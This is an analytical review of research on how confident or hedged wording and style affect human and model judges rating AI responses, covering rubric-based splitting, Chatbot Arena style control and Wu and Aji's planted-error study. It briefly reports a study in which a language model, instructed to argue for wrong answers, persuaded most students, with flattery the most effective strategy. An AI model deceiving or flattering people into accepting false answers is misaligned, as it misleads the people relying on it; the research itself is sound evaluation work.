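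Most raters of AI responses never learn how often the AI is right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how much this matters by asking participants to estimate people's weights from photographs. A fictional advisor gave either five correct weight ranges or five wrong ones, and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident. When participants learned after each photograph whether the advisor was right, they gave the confident but wrong advisor the lowest credibility ratings. Without that feedback, they found confident advisors more credible whether or not they were accurate. They also moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's advice, compared with 60% for an unconfident advisor's.

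Feedback also matters in conversations with AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had argued for wrong answers in the first four persuaded 61% of them on the last question. Without that feedback, it persuaded 89%, about the same as a model that had been right every time (90%).

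This fits the idea that people trust a source until they have evidence against it, but the researchers did not vary the model's tone. A different comparison suggests that confident assertion alone may not persuade many people. In the last question of their third experiment, the AI always argued against an answer that participants had already given correctly and with great confidence. A conversation persuaded 42% of them to accept the wrong answer, while a single line stating that it was correct, with no hedge or reason, persuaded 17%. Much of the conversations' effect must therefore have come from something besides the lack of a hedge.

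### Checking confident text less

Some of the best evidence that people check confident sources less comes from another part of the experiment on guessing weights. Sah and colleagues let 126 participants find out whether their advisor was right by giving up one ticket in a prize lottery each time. Over five rounds, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants with an unconfident advisor checked 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident advisor checked 0.63 times. Whether the advisor was right made no difference to how often they checked.

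Confident advisors were far more persuasive than unconfident ones among people who never paid for feedback on the advisor's accuracy, while confidence made no difference among those who did. This fits the idea that checking protects people from false confidence, but participants chose whether to pay, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also got the feedback only after submitting their final estimate, so they were checking the advisor's record and not the current advice. A rater who looks up a date in an AI response, by contrast, can still change their judgment of it.

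Hosking and colleagues' raters had less than three minutes for a typical pair, so they may have looked up almost nothing for either confident or cautious responses. If so, fewer searches cannot explain much of the difference between the two. The raters could still have read the confident responses less carefully or compared fewer statements with what they already knew.

Time spent on a text is easier to measure than checking, but a poor substitute for it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether claims were true and offered them advice in eight rhetorical patterns. The plainest pattern presented the key evidence directly, while others used step-by-step explanations, probing questions, omissions or absurdities. Accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it.

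People spent the least time on claims with direct advice. Probing questions took them 18 seconds longer on average but did not improve their accuracy. If direct advice resembles a confident response, the shorter time could mean people checked it less, but they may also have needed less time to understand it. Advice containing absurdities raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that noticing unreliable advice can make people examine a claim more closely. But the absurd advice could still contain the relevant facts. One example described noble gases as generous and high-class, but also correctly as odourless and not very reactive.

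The researchers call the study exploratory. They used each pattern with a different set of only five claims, so differences in results between patterns could be due to the claims. Participants' confidence rose with every pattern, even those that did not improve accuracy, so feeling sure after reading advice does not indicate that someone has checked it well.

### A good impression that spreads

Assertive wording could create a halo effect if it makes a response seem more helpful or professional and that impression carries over to judgments of its factuality. In the classic demonstration of a halo effect, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and was either warm or cold. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, though these were the same in both.

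Repetition is a useful test because readers can see it without looking anything up, and it has little to do with how well the writer knows the subject. Hosking and colleagues found that experts reported more repetition in assertive responses than in cautious ones, while the crowd reported less. A halo effect would produce this pattern. However, if the researchers divided the responses equally between conditions, the crowd reported repetition in only about five cautious responses and three or four assertive ones, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

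In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. This also suggests that liking a source affects how people judge its claims. However, the researchers did not assign the models to flatter some people and not others, so a model may have flattered people more when they were already starting to accept its answer.

If confident wording works by making readers think better of the writer, it should usually also raise their trust. When Park and colleagues swapped words to make the same explanation sound hedged or confident, the tone affected how many errors people reported but not their trust, which is hard to explain with either the halo effect or the confidence heuristic. But people's ratings of a source do not always match their behaviour. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people who never paid for feedback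 rated their advisors as less credible than people who paid did, yet they still followed confident advisors much more than unconfident ones. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback recognised that a model that was always wrong made more mistakes than one that was always right, but they followed both equally on the last question. A questionnaire about trust could therefore miss an effect of confidence on judgment.

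### What a hedge claims and where it points

Some readers may excuse an error in a hedged statement because the claim is weaker. On its own, this would lead people to report fewer errors in hedged responses, the opposite of what Hosking and colleagues found. Some readers may still do this, but if so, other causes must outweigh the effect.

Hedges such as "I think" and "possibly" can also show raters where to look for errors. A rater with three minutes and a dozen statements has to choose which to examine, and a hedge suggests where an error might be. Under this explanation, raters are just as suspicious of confident text, but without hedges they have less idea which statements to check.

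Hedges help people find errors only if they appear more often on false statements than on true ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording of each explanation matched the model's internal confidence. Hedges placed at random would lead raters to mark more true statements as errors.

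If a writer hedges everything, the hedges don't show readers which claims are most doubtful. Hosking and colleagues told their models to be uncertain throughout, so this explanation probably accounts for less of their result than it would in a text with one or two hedges. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people saw variation in an advisor's confidence as a further sign of expertise, and advisors could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. A response that hedges only its doubtful claims might therefore earn more trust than one that hedges everything, while also making errors easier to find.

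### Difficult language

Long words and technical terms could affect error counts for some of the same reasons as confident wording. Hosking and colleagues expected raters to take such language as a sign of expertise, but found no effect on the number of errors they reported.

In 2006, Oppenheimer gave a reason to expect the opposite. He replaced simple words with longer synonyms in texts such as application essays for graduate school, and readers thought the writers of the more complicated versions were less intelligent. They also thought an author was more intelligent when he simplified the wording of a dissertation abstract. Oppenheimer attributed this to fluency, the ease with which people process a text. Readers blame the author when a text is hard to read, even if the cause is irrelevant, such as the font.

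The two ideas apply to different kinds of difficult wording. Oppenheimer tested long words where shorter ones would have worked as well. Technical terms often have no short equivalent, and using them correctly is evidence of knowledge. An instruction to use long words and technical terms, like the one Hosking and colleagues gave, probably produces both needlessly long words and useful technical terms.

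Complex language can also hide errors even when it doesn't impress readers, because someone who doesn't understand a sentence can't tell whether it is false. This would lower sensitivity, while a poor opinion of the author would lower the threshold for reporting an error. Lower sensitivity reduces hits and a lower threshold increases them, so the total number of reports could stay the same even though raters had become worse at the task. Both changes should increase false alarms.

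### Measurements that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test several explanations at once. Researchers would start with fixed texts, plant errors in half of them, and write a confident and a hedged version of each. Raters would mark the exact words they think are false. If hedges draw readers' attention to the hedged sentences, the extra reports in the hedged version should be on those sentences, including true ones. If confidence changes readers' opinion of the writer, reports should change throughout the text, even on sentences worded identically in both versions, so the texts should include some of these.

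Researchers could test whether people check confident text less by recording which statements raters look up and whether they find the answer. Measuring only the time spent on a response would not distinguish checking from slow reading. Researchers could also let only some raters search. If a confident tone has the same effect on raters who cannot look anything up, fewer searches cannot be the main cause. Giving every rater outside evidence would show whether tone still affects their judgments when they have the facts.

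Measuring false alarms takes more data than most experiments collect. Park and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate of 15.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from that rate to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 570 independent judgments of sound text in each tone. With less data, an experimenter could easily find fewer hits and no clear change in false alarms, and wrongly conclude that confident wording had made raters worse at telling flawed from sound text.

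Even a large experiment would have trouble separating a halo effect from the confidence heuristic, because both raise the threshold for reporting an error. One way to separate them is to ask some raters only about faults unrelated to knowledge, such as repetition, in equally repetitive texts. Another is to tell raters how often the writer has been right before. This should weaken the confidence heuristic, but it gives people little reason to stop liking a pleasant text.

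The work on witnesses suggests a further test. An experimenter could put an obvious mistake, such as placing the Suez Canal in Morocco, near the start of both the confident and hesitant versions, and a subtle one near the end. Readers who notice the first mistake should trust the confident writer less than the hesitant one. If they had been taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, they should report the second mistake at least as often in the confident version as in the hesitant one.

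## The argument that splitting a judgment only moves the influence

Whatever the cause, confident wording affected people who were already answering a narrow question about factual errors. One could conclude that splitting a judgment into criteria only moves the influence of style into the separate scores. Developers still have good reasons to split judgments, most of them unrelated to style.

### The case for narrow questions

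In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had a small language model answer questions from supplied passages. Workers marked where the answers were irrelevant or repetitive, contained wrong or unverifiable facts, or left out information. They also compared answers by overall quality, but agreed with one another more about the specific faults. Either task took about six minutes per question, in which a worker could mark one answer or compare four.

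The researchers then trained reward models on these judgments. The model for missing information picked the same answer as people in 70.9% of pairs, while the model for overall preference did so in only 57.2%. Guessing would score about 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous. However, the workers could agree with one another, and a reward model could predict their answers well, even if they were wrong. This would happen if a confident tone misled them all in the same way.

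Separate scores also show trade-offs that an overall score would hide. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the trained model's answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality reward model passed fell from 86% to 76%.

Later work supports using narrow questions with model judges too. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) split the relevance of search results into exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and the combined grades ranked search systems almost exactly as human judgments did (a rank correlation of 0.99). *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges agreed less with people when the judges' instructions omitted the criteria. But in a test on legal tasks that Chen and colleagues describe, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the correct quality ranking, while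 direct comparisons of responses reached 0.91.

The best argument for narrow questions here is that someone can check the answers, which makes the influence of style easier to find even if splitting the judgment doesn't reduce it. An independent checker can establish whether a response contains a false date, but there is no correct overall score to compare a 4 out of 5 with. Hosking and colleagues could measure the effect of assertiveness on factuality judgments only because they had asked about factuality separately.

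### The argument against, premise by premise

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. Raters see the style of a response while they answer each question about it.
2. They do not fully verify their answers, and rely partly on impressions.
3. Style pushes those impressions in the same direction on different criteria.
4. A score that combines the answers therefore keeps the influence of style.

A developer can hide the style from raters by rewriting a response as bare claims before anyone judges it. But the argument is about splitting the question, not the text, so raters still see the whole response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asks a model judge about each criterion in a separate call to avoid halo effects. This does not help enough, because *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that scoring criteria independently weakened judges' tendency to give them similar scores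 but did not end it.

The claim that raters don't fully verify their answers is easier to dispute, because raters can be given the material they need to answer a narrow question. Wu and colleagues gave their workers the relevant passages. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested how faithfully model judges follow the meaning of a rubric. Six of the seven judges of summaries did best on consistency, which they could check against the source, and worst on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency. The test did not concern tone, but it suggests that judges apply a criterion more faithfully when they have something to check the text against.

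However, checking reduces the influence of style only on the claims that are checked. Suppose a rater verifies 60% of the relevant claims and relies on impressions for the rest. If tone affects only the impressions, 40% of its influence remains. More remains if the confident tone also makes the rater check less.

Style may not affect every criterion in the same way. Hosking and colleagues found a clear effect on only some error types. Some features of style may have little effect on current model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found very little bias towards longer responses when the judges compared pairs of responses.

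But in the published percentages, the crowd's error rate fell relative to the experts' from cautious to assertive responses, by about 17 percentage points for factuality, 11 for inconsistency, 7 for repetition, 3 for formatting, 2 for contradiction and 1 for relevance. The experts checked so few responses that the smaller figures could easily be zero or negative. Still, the argument only needs style to affect one criterion, unless effects on others offset it.

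The conclusion is the weakest step, because a combined score can keep some of style's influence without keeping all of it. A rater who gives only an overall score can reward style directly and decide how much everything else counts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked model judges for an overall preference and for preferences on five criteria. Across the models being compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score but only 0.11 with the conciseness score. Changing one important fact in every response lowered the overall score by 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A developer who sets the weights for each criterion can give style less influence than these judges did.

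An overall verdict can also depend on things that no criterion covers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own criterion scores could explain between 10% and 74% of the variation in their overall verdicts. The rest may be bias or noise, and a fixed sum of the criterion scores excludes it.

If style has already influenced the score for a criterion, fixed weights cannot correct it. In the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, correctness also had a correlation of 0.88 with the overall score. Style may have influenced the correctness scores, or the models with better style may also have been right more often. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that rubric-based preferences generally became less accurate when the worse response was longer or had more formatting, though this may be partly because the rubrics included unnecessary criteria about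 style.

### When the combined score depends less on style

Some algebra shows what the argument needs. Let s be 0 for a hedged version of a response and 1 for an assertive version with the same content. The score on criterion k is

rₖ = qₖ + bₖs + eₖ

where qₖ is the true quality on that criterion, bₖ is the pull of assertiveness on the score, and eₖ is random noise that averages zero. All scores run from 0 to 1. If the weights wₖ are not negative and sum to one, the combined score is

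R = Σ wₖqₖ + (Σ wₖbₖ)s + Σ wₖeₖ

The combined pull is therefore B = Σ wₖbₖ, the weighted average of the separate pulls. If every bₖ is smaller than b_h, the pull on a holistic score, then B is also smaller than b_h, whatever the weights. The same holds if every bₖ is larger. Otherwise, how B compares with b_h depends on the weights.

To see why the two might differ, suppose a holistic rater silently judges the same criteria. Let aₖ be the pull of assertiveness on each silent judgment, vₖ the weight the rater gives it, and d any direct liking for an assertive tone. Then b_h = Σ vₖaₖ + d, and

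B − b_h = Σ wₖ(bₖ − aₖ) + Σ (wₖ − vₖ)aₖ − d

Each part of this difference corresponds to a change that splitting the judgment makes:

| Change | Part of the formula | Effect on the combined pull |
|---|---|---|
| Raters answer an explicit question | Σ wₖ(bₖ − aₖ) | Lower if the question makes them check more |
| The developer sets the weights | Σ (wₖ − vₖ)aₖ | Higher if weight shifts to criteria that tone affects more |
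| Liking for the tone no longer counts | −d | Lower if raters like an assertive tone |

The combined pull is below the holistic pull when the sum of these parts is negative, equal to it when the sum is zero, and above it when the sum is positive. The claim that splitting *only* moves the influence is therefore quite strong. It requires either that explicit questions prompt no extra checking, the weights stay effectively the same and raters have no direct liking for the tone, or that the gains and losses happen to cancel.

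### More criteria and more raters

Averaging many judgments reduces independent noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that style adds to all of them. If m raters each answer K equally weighted questions, and every answer has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/(Km). But if assertiveness raises every answer by 0.1, it also raises the average by 0.1, however many answers there are.

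Averaging can make a shared bias more likely to determine which response scores higher. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is assertive and the other is hedged. Assertiveness raises each score by 0.1, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.2. If one rater answers one question about each response, the assertive response scores higher about 64% of the time. If 20 raters each answer five questions about each response, its average is higher more than 99.9% of the time.

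A judge can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* found two model judges that gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but were severely biased towards responses in a particular position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the general point that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other.

A bias that raises every system's grades equally doesn't change their ranking. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, the combined grades tended to be higher than people's, but equally so for every search system, so the order hardly changed. A bias towards assertive text doesn't cancel out in this way, because some responses are more assertive than others.

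Even noise averages out less than the formula suggests if a rater's errors on different criteria are correlated. If the correlation between them is ρ, K criteria reduce noise only as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured such correlations in essay scoring, after accounting for essay quality because good essays tend to be good in several ways. For model judges, the median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, and the correlations for human raters were mostly higher. At 0.37, ten criteria reduce noise only about as much as 2.3 independent ones would.

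### Giving factuality more weight

A developer who worries about false statements may give factuality more weight in the total score. If tone affects the factuality score more than any other, this makes the total depend more on tone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assertive tone raises the factuality score by 0.20, the relevance score by 0.05 and the formatting score by nothing. It raises a holistic score by 0.12, and holistic raters implicitly give factual accuracy a weight of 0.20. The table divides the weight not given to factuality equally between relevance and formatting. The last column shows how much more accurate a hedged response must be to tie with an assertive one that is equally relevant and well formatted, which is the pull of tone on the overall score divided by the weight on factuality.

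| Score | Weight on factuality | Pull of assertive tone | Lead in accuracy needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Combined, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Combined, factuality favoured | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Combined, factuality dominant | 0.80 | 0.165 | 0.21 |

With equal weights, the combined score depends less on tone than the holistic score does. The two scores depend on tone equally when factuality has a weight of about 0.54, and at higher factuality weights the combined score depends on tone more.

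But the values in the last column fall as the weight rises. A higher weight makes accuracy count for more as well as tone, so a slightly smaller lead in accuracy is enough to offset an assertive tone. Cutting the weight on factuality to reduce the influence of tone would therefore be a mistake. The developer would do better to reduce tone's effect on the factuality score, for example by giving raters the evidence they need. As long as that effect is 0.20, no weighting can bring the required lead below 0.20.

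Hosking and colleagues' published percentages show the same pattern. Weighting the changes for the six error types equally gives an average pull of about 7 percentage points. If factuality gets half the weight and the other five types share the rest, the pull rises to about 11 points.

### Correcting scores for style

An analyst can let style affect ratings and try to subtract its effect afterwards. The best-known example is the style control on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' responses. LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024), and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain how it works in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

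The leaderboard normally uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength β and predicts the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best predict the votes. Style control adds a term to the prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here z is the difference in a style feature between the two responses, and γ is how much that feature affects votes. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so responses of 600 and 400 tokens (word pieces) give z = 0.2. If γ were 1 and the models were equally strong, the longer of these responses would win 55% of the time. The regression would attribute that advantage to length and still estimate the models as equally strong.

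Li and colleagues also included counts of headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control on another leaderboard. Neither Arena article lists a feature that measures assertiveness, though an analyst could add one, such as the number of boosters minus the number of hedges.

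The correction is misleading when style is related to real quality. Suppose true accuracy changes with assertiveness, so that q = α + cs + u, where α is a constant and u is the part of accuracy unrelated to style. The rating is then

r = α + (b + c)s + u + e

A regression of the ratings on style estimates b + c, the raters' bias plus any real difference in accuracy, without separating the two. If assertive responses are really 10 points more accurate and bias adds another 5, the correction subtracts all 15 points and so penalises assertive responses for their greater accuracy.

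Hosking and colleagues' results suggest the opposite problem, that a correction could remove too little of the bias. The crowd reported factual errors at a rate 4.9 points lower for assertive responses, so a correction based on those ratings would lower the assertive responses' scores by 4.9 points and make the two groups look equally accurate. But the experts found more errors in the assertive responses. If the experts were right, the bias was about 17 points, and the correction would remove less than a third of it.

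The leaderboard avoids part of this problem because each language model has its own β, so a model that is generally both wordy and good does not by itself distort γ. The distortion occurs when a model's longer responses are also its better ones. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more likely to be correct. Arena likewise acknowledges that positive responses may really be better.

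*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar regression to automated comparisons. It treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that length helps a model win votes and the analyst wants to remove that effect. Removing it also removes the credit for any useful content in the extra text.

Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials, which would separate the effect of style from that of quality. For factuality, researchers can also estimate the bias by independently fact-checking a sample of responses to estimate their true accuracy. Overall preferences can't be checked this way, so splitting the judgment makes a better correction possible even when the raw scores are no less biased.

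### Removed, reduced or moved

To say what splitting a judgment achieves, a study has to measure the holistic pull b_h and the combined pull B on the same texts. It should change the tone while keeping the content fixed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses this method on descriptions of scientific ideas, and counts any systematic change in a judge's score after a style-only rewrite as bias. The result can then fall under one of three outcomes:

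| Outcome | Combined pull | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Close to zero | All pulls close to zero |
| Reduced | Clearly smaller than the holistic pull, but not close to zero | At least one pull remains |
| Moved | About as large as the holistic pull, or larger | Tone affects criteria that do not ask about it |

Splitting a judgment removes the influence of style only if style's effect on every part is close to zero, because opposite effects on two parts can cancel out under one set of weights and reappear under another. A small study that finds no significant effect does not show that the influence is gone. Researchers should decide in advance what margin counts as close to zero, and the whole confidence interval for each effect should fall within it.

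In the invented example, equal weights reduce the influence of tone, while a weight of 0.80 on factuality moves that influence and increases it. Yet an assertive tone still offsets much less inaccuracy under the heavily weighted score than under the holistic score. A study should therefore also report how much more accurate a hedged response must be to match an assertive one, particularly if the holistic and combined scores use different scales.

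By these definitions, splitting the judgment did not remove the influence of tone in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, because tone still affected the raters' separate judgments of factuality. It is unknown whether splitting reduced the influence or moved it. Overall scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, but some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, and nobody established what the overall scores should have been. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people score accuracy separately for answers with deliberate flaws.

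## Scoring accuracy separately from helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji planted errors in some answers, then asked people for both an overall choice and a separate judgment of accuracy. They varied length and grammar but not assertiveness, so the study tests whether asking about accuracy separately helps raters, and bears only indirectly on tone.

### Twelve kinds of answer

The researchers chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, that ordinary people could be expected to judge. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each. One was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors, and one had about three major ones. The other two had no planted factual errors but imitated learners of English. The "advanced learner" made two or three small slips, and the "intermediate learner" made at least five serious grammatical mistakes. Each kind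 was written at about 100 words and again at about 50, giving twelve answers per question. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so the researchers reviewed every answer and edited where necessary.

Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts and bad suggestions. One answer with minor errors recommends sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. The corresponding answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Some of this is bad advice rather than a strictly false statement, but a rater could doubt the coffee recommendation without checking Wikipedia.

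Pairing every answer with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowd was 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The 20 experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so they were experts in English but not necessarily in the questions' subjects. They judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges.

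### One overall choice

For each pair, the judge chose the better answer or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two kinds of answer have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and its rating rises when it scores better than expected and falls when it scores worse. The table gives the final ratings for seven of the twelve kinds.

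| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Intermediate learner | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

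The crowd's ratings put correct answers only 66 points above answers with several major errors, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%. For the experts, the gap is 270 points and the expected score is 83%. Ties count as half a win, so a score of 59% could mean that 40% of the crowd chose the correct answer, 38% declared a tie and 22% chose the answer with major errors.

Crowd judges gave more weight to length than to errors. A long answer with several major errors would score 58% against a short correct one with the crowd, and 31% with the experts. GPT-4 rarely preferred an answer with major errors to a correct one of the same length, but it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. The researchers found from its explanations that it sometimes identified the errors and still chose the longer answer, partly because the instructions asked judges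 to consider the level of detail as well as accuracy.

In *Style Over Substance*, experts strongly preferred the intermediate learner's answers to those with several major factual errors, while the crowd rated the two about equally. The abstract is therefore too broad when it states that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The experts' ratings are also imprecise. In 200 comparisons, each kind of answer appears only about 33 times, so by a rough calculation the gap between any two ratings has a margin of error of more than 100 points. The experts clearly penalised major errors, but differences of 50 points in their column mean little. On individual comparisons, they agreed with the crowd and with GPT-4 only slightly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was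 0.08 with the crowd and 0.09 with GPT-4.

### Three questions about the same answers

Wu and Aji then asked the crowd, the experts and GPT-4 which answer was better on accuracy, on helpfulness and on language. They defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency. The next table shows the overall and accuracy ratings as expected scores for the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
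|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct against short with major errors | 55% | 51% | 76% | 81% | 90% | 91% |
| Long correct against short correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 69% | 90% | 56% |
| Long correct against long by intermediate learner | 61% | 56% | 58% | 65% | 98% | 74% |

A good judge of accuracy would give the first pair a score near 100%. The other two pairs contain no planted factual errors, so their accuracy scores should be near 50%.

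Asking only about accuracy did not help crowd workers detect errors. When they compared two short answers, they identified the more accurate one barely more often than chance. They also still judged long correct answers to be more accurate than short correct ones. The experts' scores did not clearly change either, and the researchers suggest that the experts had already been putting accuracy first.

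GPT-4's judgments changed a great deal when it scored accuracy separately. Its preference for long correct answers over short ones almost disappeared. In overall judgments, it had also preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, with an expected score of 65% for the long answers. On accuracy, it preferred the short correct answers, with an expected score of 72%.

GPT-4 could gain from a question about accuracy alone because it had already been detecting many of the errors but giving length more weight. Such a question stops a judge from weighing errors against length, but it does little for raters who miss errors because they don't check facts, unless it also makes them check.

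However, the crowd may not have been reading carefully. The intermediate learner's answer about stress includes the phrase "get with plenty sleep", an error readers can spot without looking anything up. Yet when the question was about language, the crowd's judgments gave correct answers an expected score of only 56% against the intermediate learner's, compared with 66% for the experts. Hosking and colleagues had better evidence that their crowd was paying attention, since those raters marked down nearly all the responses that answered the wrong request. A careful crowd that didn't check facts might have gained more from the accuracy question than this one did, at least for errors as plain as the one about coffee.

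Some of the preference for long answers could also come from how raters interpret "accurate". A rater could reasonably call a correct 100-word answer more accurate than a correct 50-word one because it contains more true statements. But length can also raise people's confidence in an answer without good reason, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found.

### One screen or three separate requests

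The human raters saw the accuracy, helpfulness and language questions on one screen, while GPT-4 answered each in a separate request. Wu and Aji also tried giving GPT-4 all three questions at once and telling it to judge each aspect independently.

That made GPT-4's accuracy judgments worse. The expected score of a long correct answer against a short correct one rose from 56% to 69%, and that of a correct answer against the intermediate learner's rose from 74% to 90%. GPT-4 now also rated long answers with one minor error as more accurate than short answers with none. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which judgments made together influence one another.

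People too might have done better if each question had been on a separate screen or given to a different rater, but the researchers did not test this. Their human results therefore apply to a fairly weak form of splitting, in which raters are still thinking about helpfulness and language while they judge accuracy.

GPT-4 did not fully separate its judgments of accuracy and language even when it made them in separate requests. When it judged language, it preferred correct answers to answers with several major factual errors by an expected score of 92%, although the researchers had planted no language mistakes in either. The task format may exaggerate this effect. If two answers are equally well written, the right choice is a tie, but the model judges declared fewer ties than people did. A judge that avoids ties must choose on some other basis, so even a slight preference for the correct answer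 can decide nearly every comparison.

### Putting the scores back together

GPT-4's improvement on accuracy doesn't fully carry over to a score that averages the three questions. Long correct answers led short ones by 42 points on accuracy, 375 on helpfulness and 216 on language. The average lead is 211 points, compared with 386 in the overall ratings. But the penalty for several major errors also shrinks, from 621 points in the overall ratings to an average of 428. As a share of that penalty, the advantage of length falls from 62% in the overall ratings to 49% in the average, compared with 10% on accuracy alone.

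Splitting the judgment reduced the influence of length on GPT-4, but weighting the separate scores equally undid much of that reduction. Some of the remaining influence is legitimate, because a longer answer can be more helpful. A 216-point lead on language is harder to justify when both answers are correct and differ mainly in length.

The experts gave long answers an average lead of 137 points across the three questions, almost the same as their overall lead of 133. There were too few comparisons to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

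Wu and Aji recommended against merging the scores, since nobody has established how much each aspect should count. They titled the section on their human results "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" That advice fits their data, but GPT-4's advantage over the crowd in 2023 is weak evidence about current model judges. Feuer and colleagues later found judges that gave style more weight than factuality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judges preferred formatted text to plain prose far more often than two human readers did.

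### Later ratings by people

Several later projects collected separate human ratings, but none of those described here repeated the comparison on answers with known errors.

*HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset for training language models, contains human ratings of responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this to only 73.0%.

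Accurate answers are usually more helpful, so a developer would hope for a strong correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings. But the same correlation would appear if raters formed one impression of a response and used it for both ratings. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check independently which responses were correct, then see whether the correctness ratings match the facts or the raters' impression.

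A larger successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Initially, they agreed only very slightly more about correctness than about helpfulness, which suggests that correctness was not a much more definite question. A version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness. After quality checks, including at least two human reviews of each annotation, the figures rose to 0.715 and 0.706, an increase far larger than the difference between correctness and helpfulness.

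The workers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* agreed more about specific faults, but they marked the faults in the text and had the relevant passages in front of them. That may have helped more than the separate question did.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) then added overall preferences with written reasons. Annotators were advised to focus on substance. A language model classified their reasons and found that only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned matters close to the rated attributes, such as correctness. The guidance may have worked, but a rater who believed a false statement because it sounded confident would give correctness as the reason. Written reasons are therefore poor evidence about whether a confident style influenced raters.

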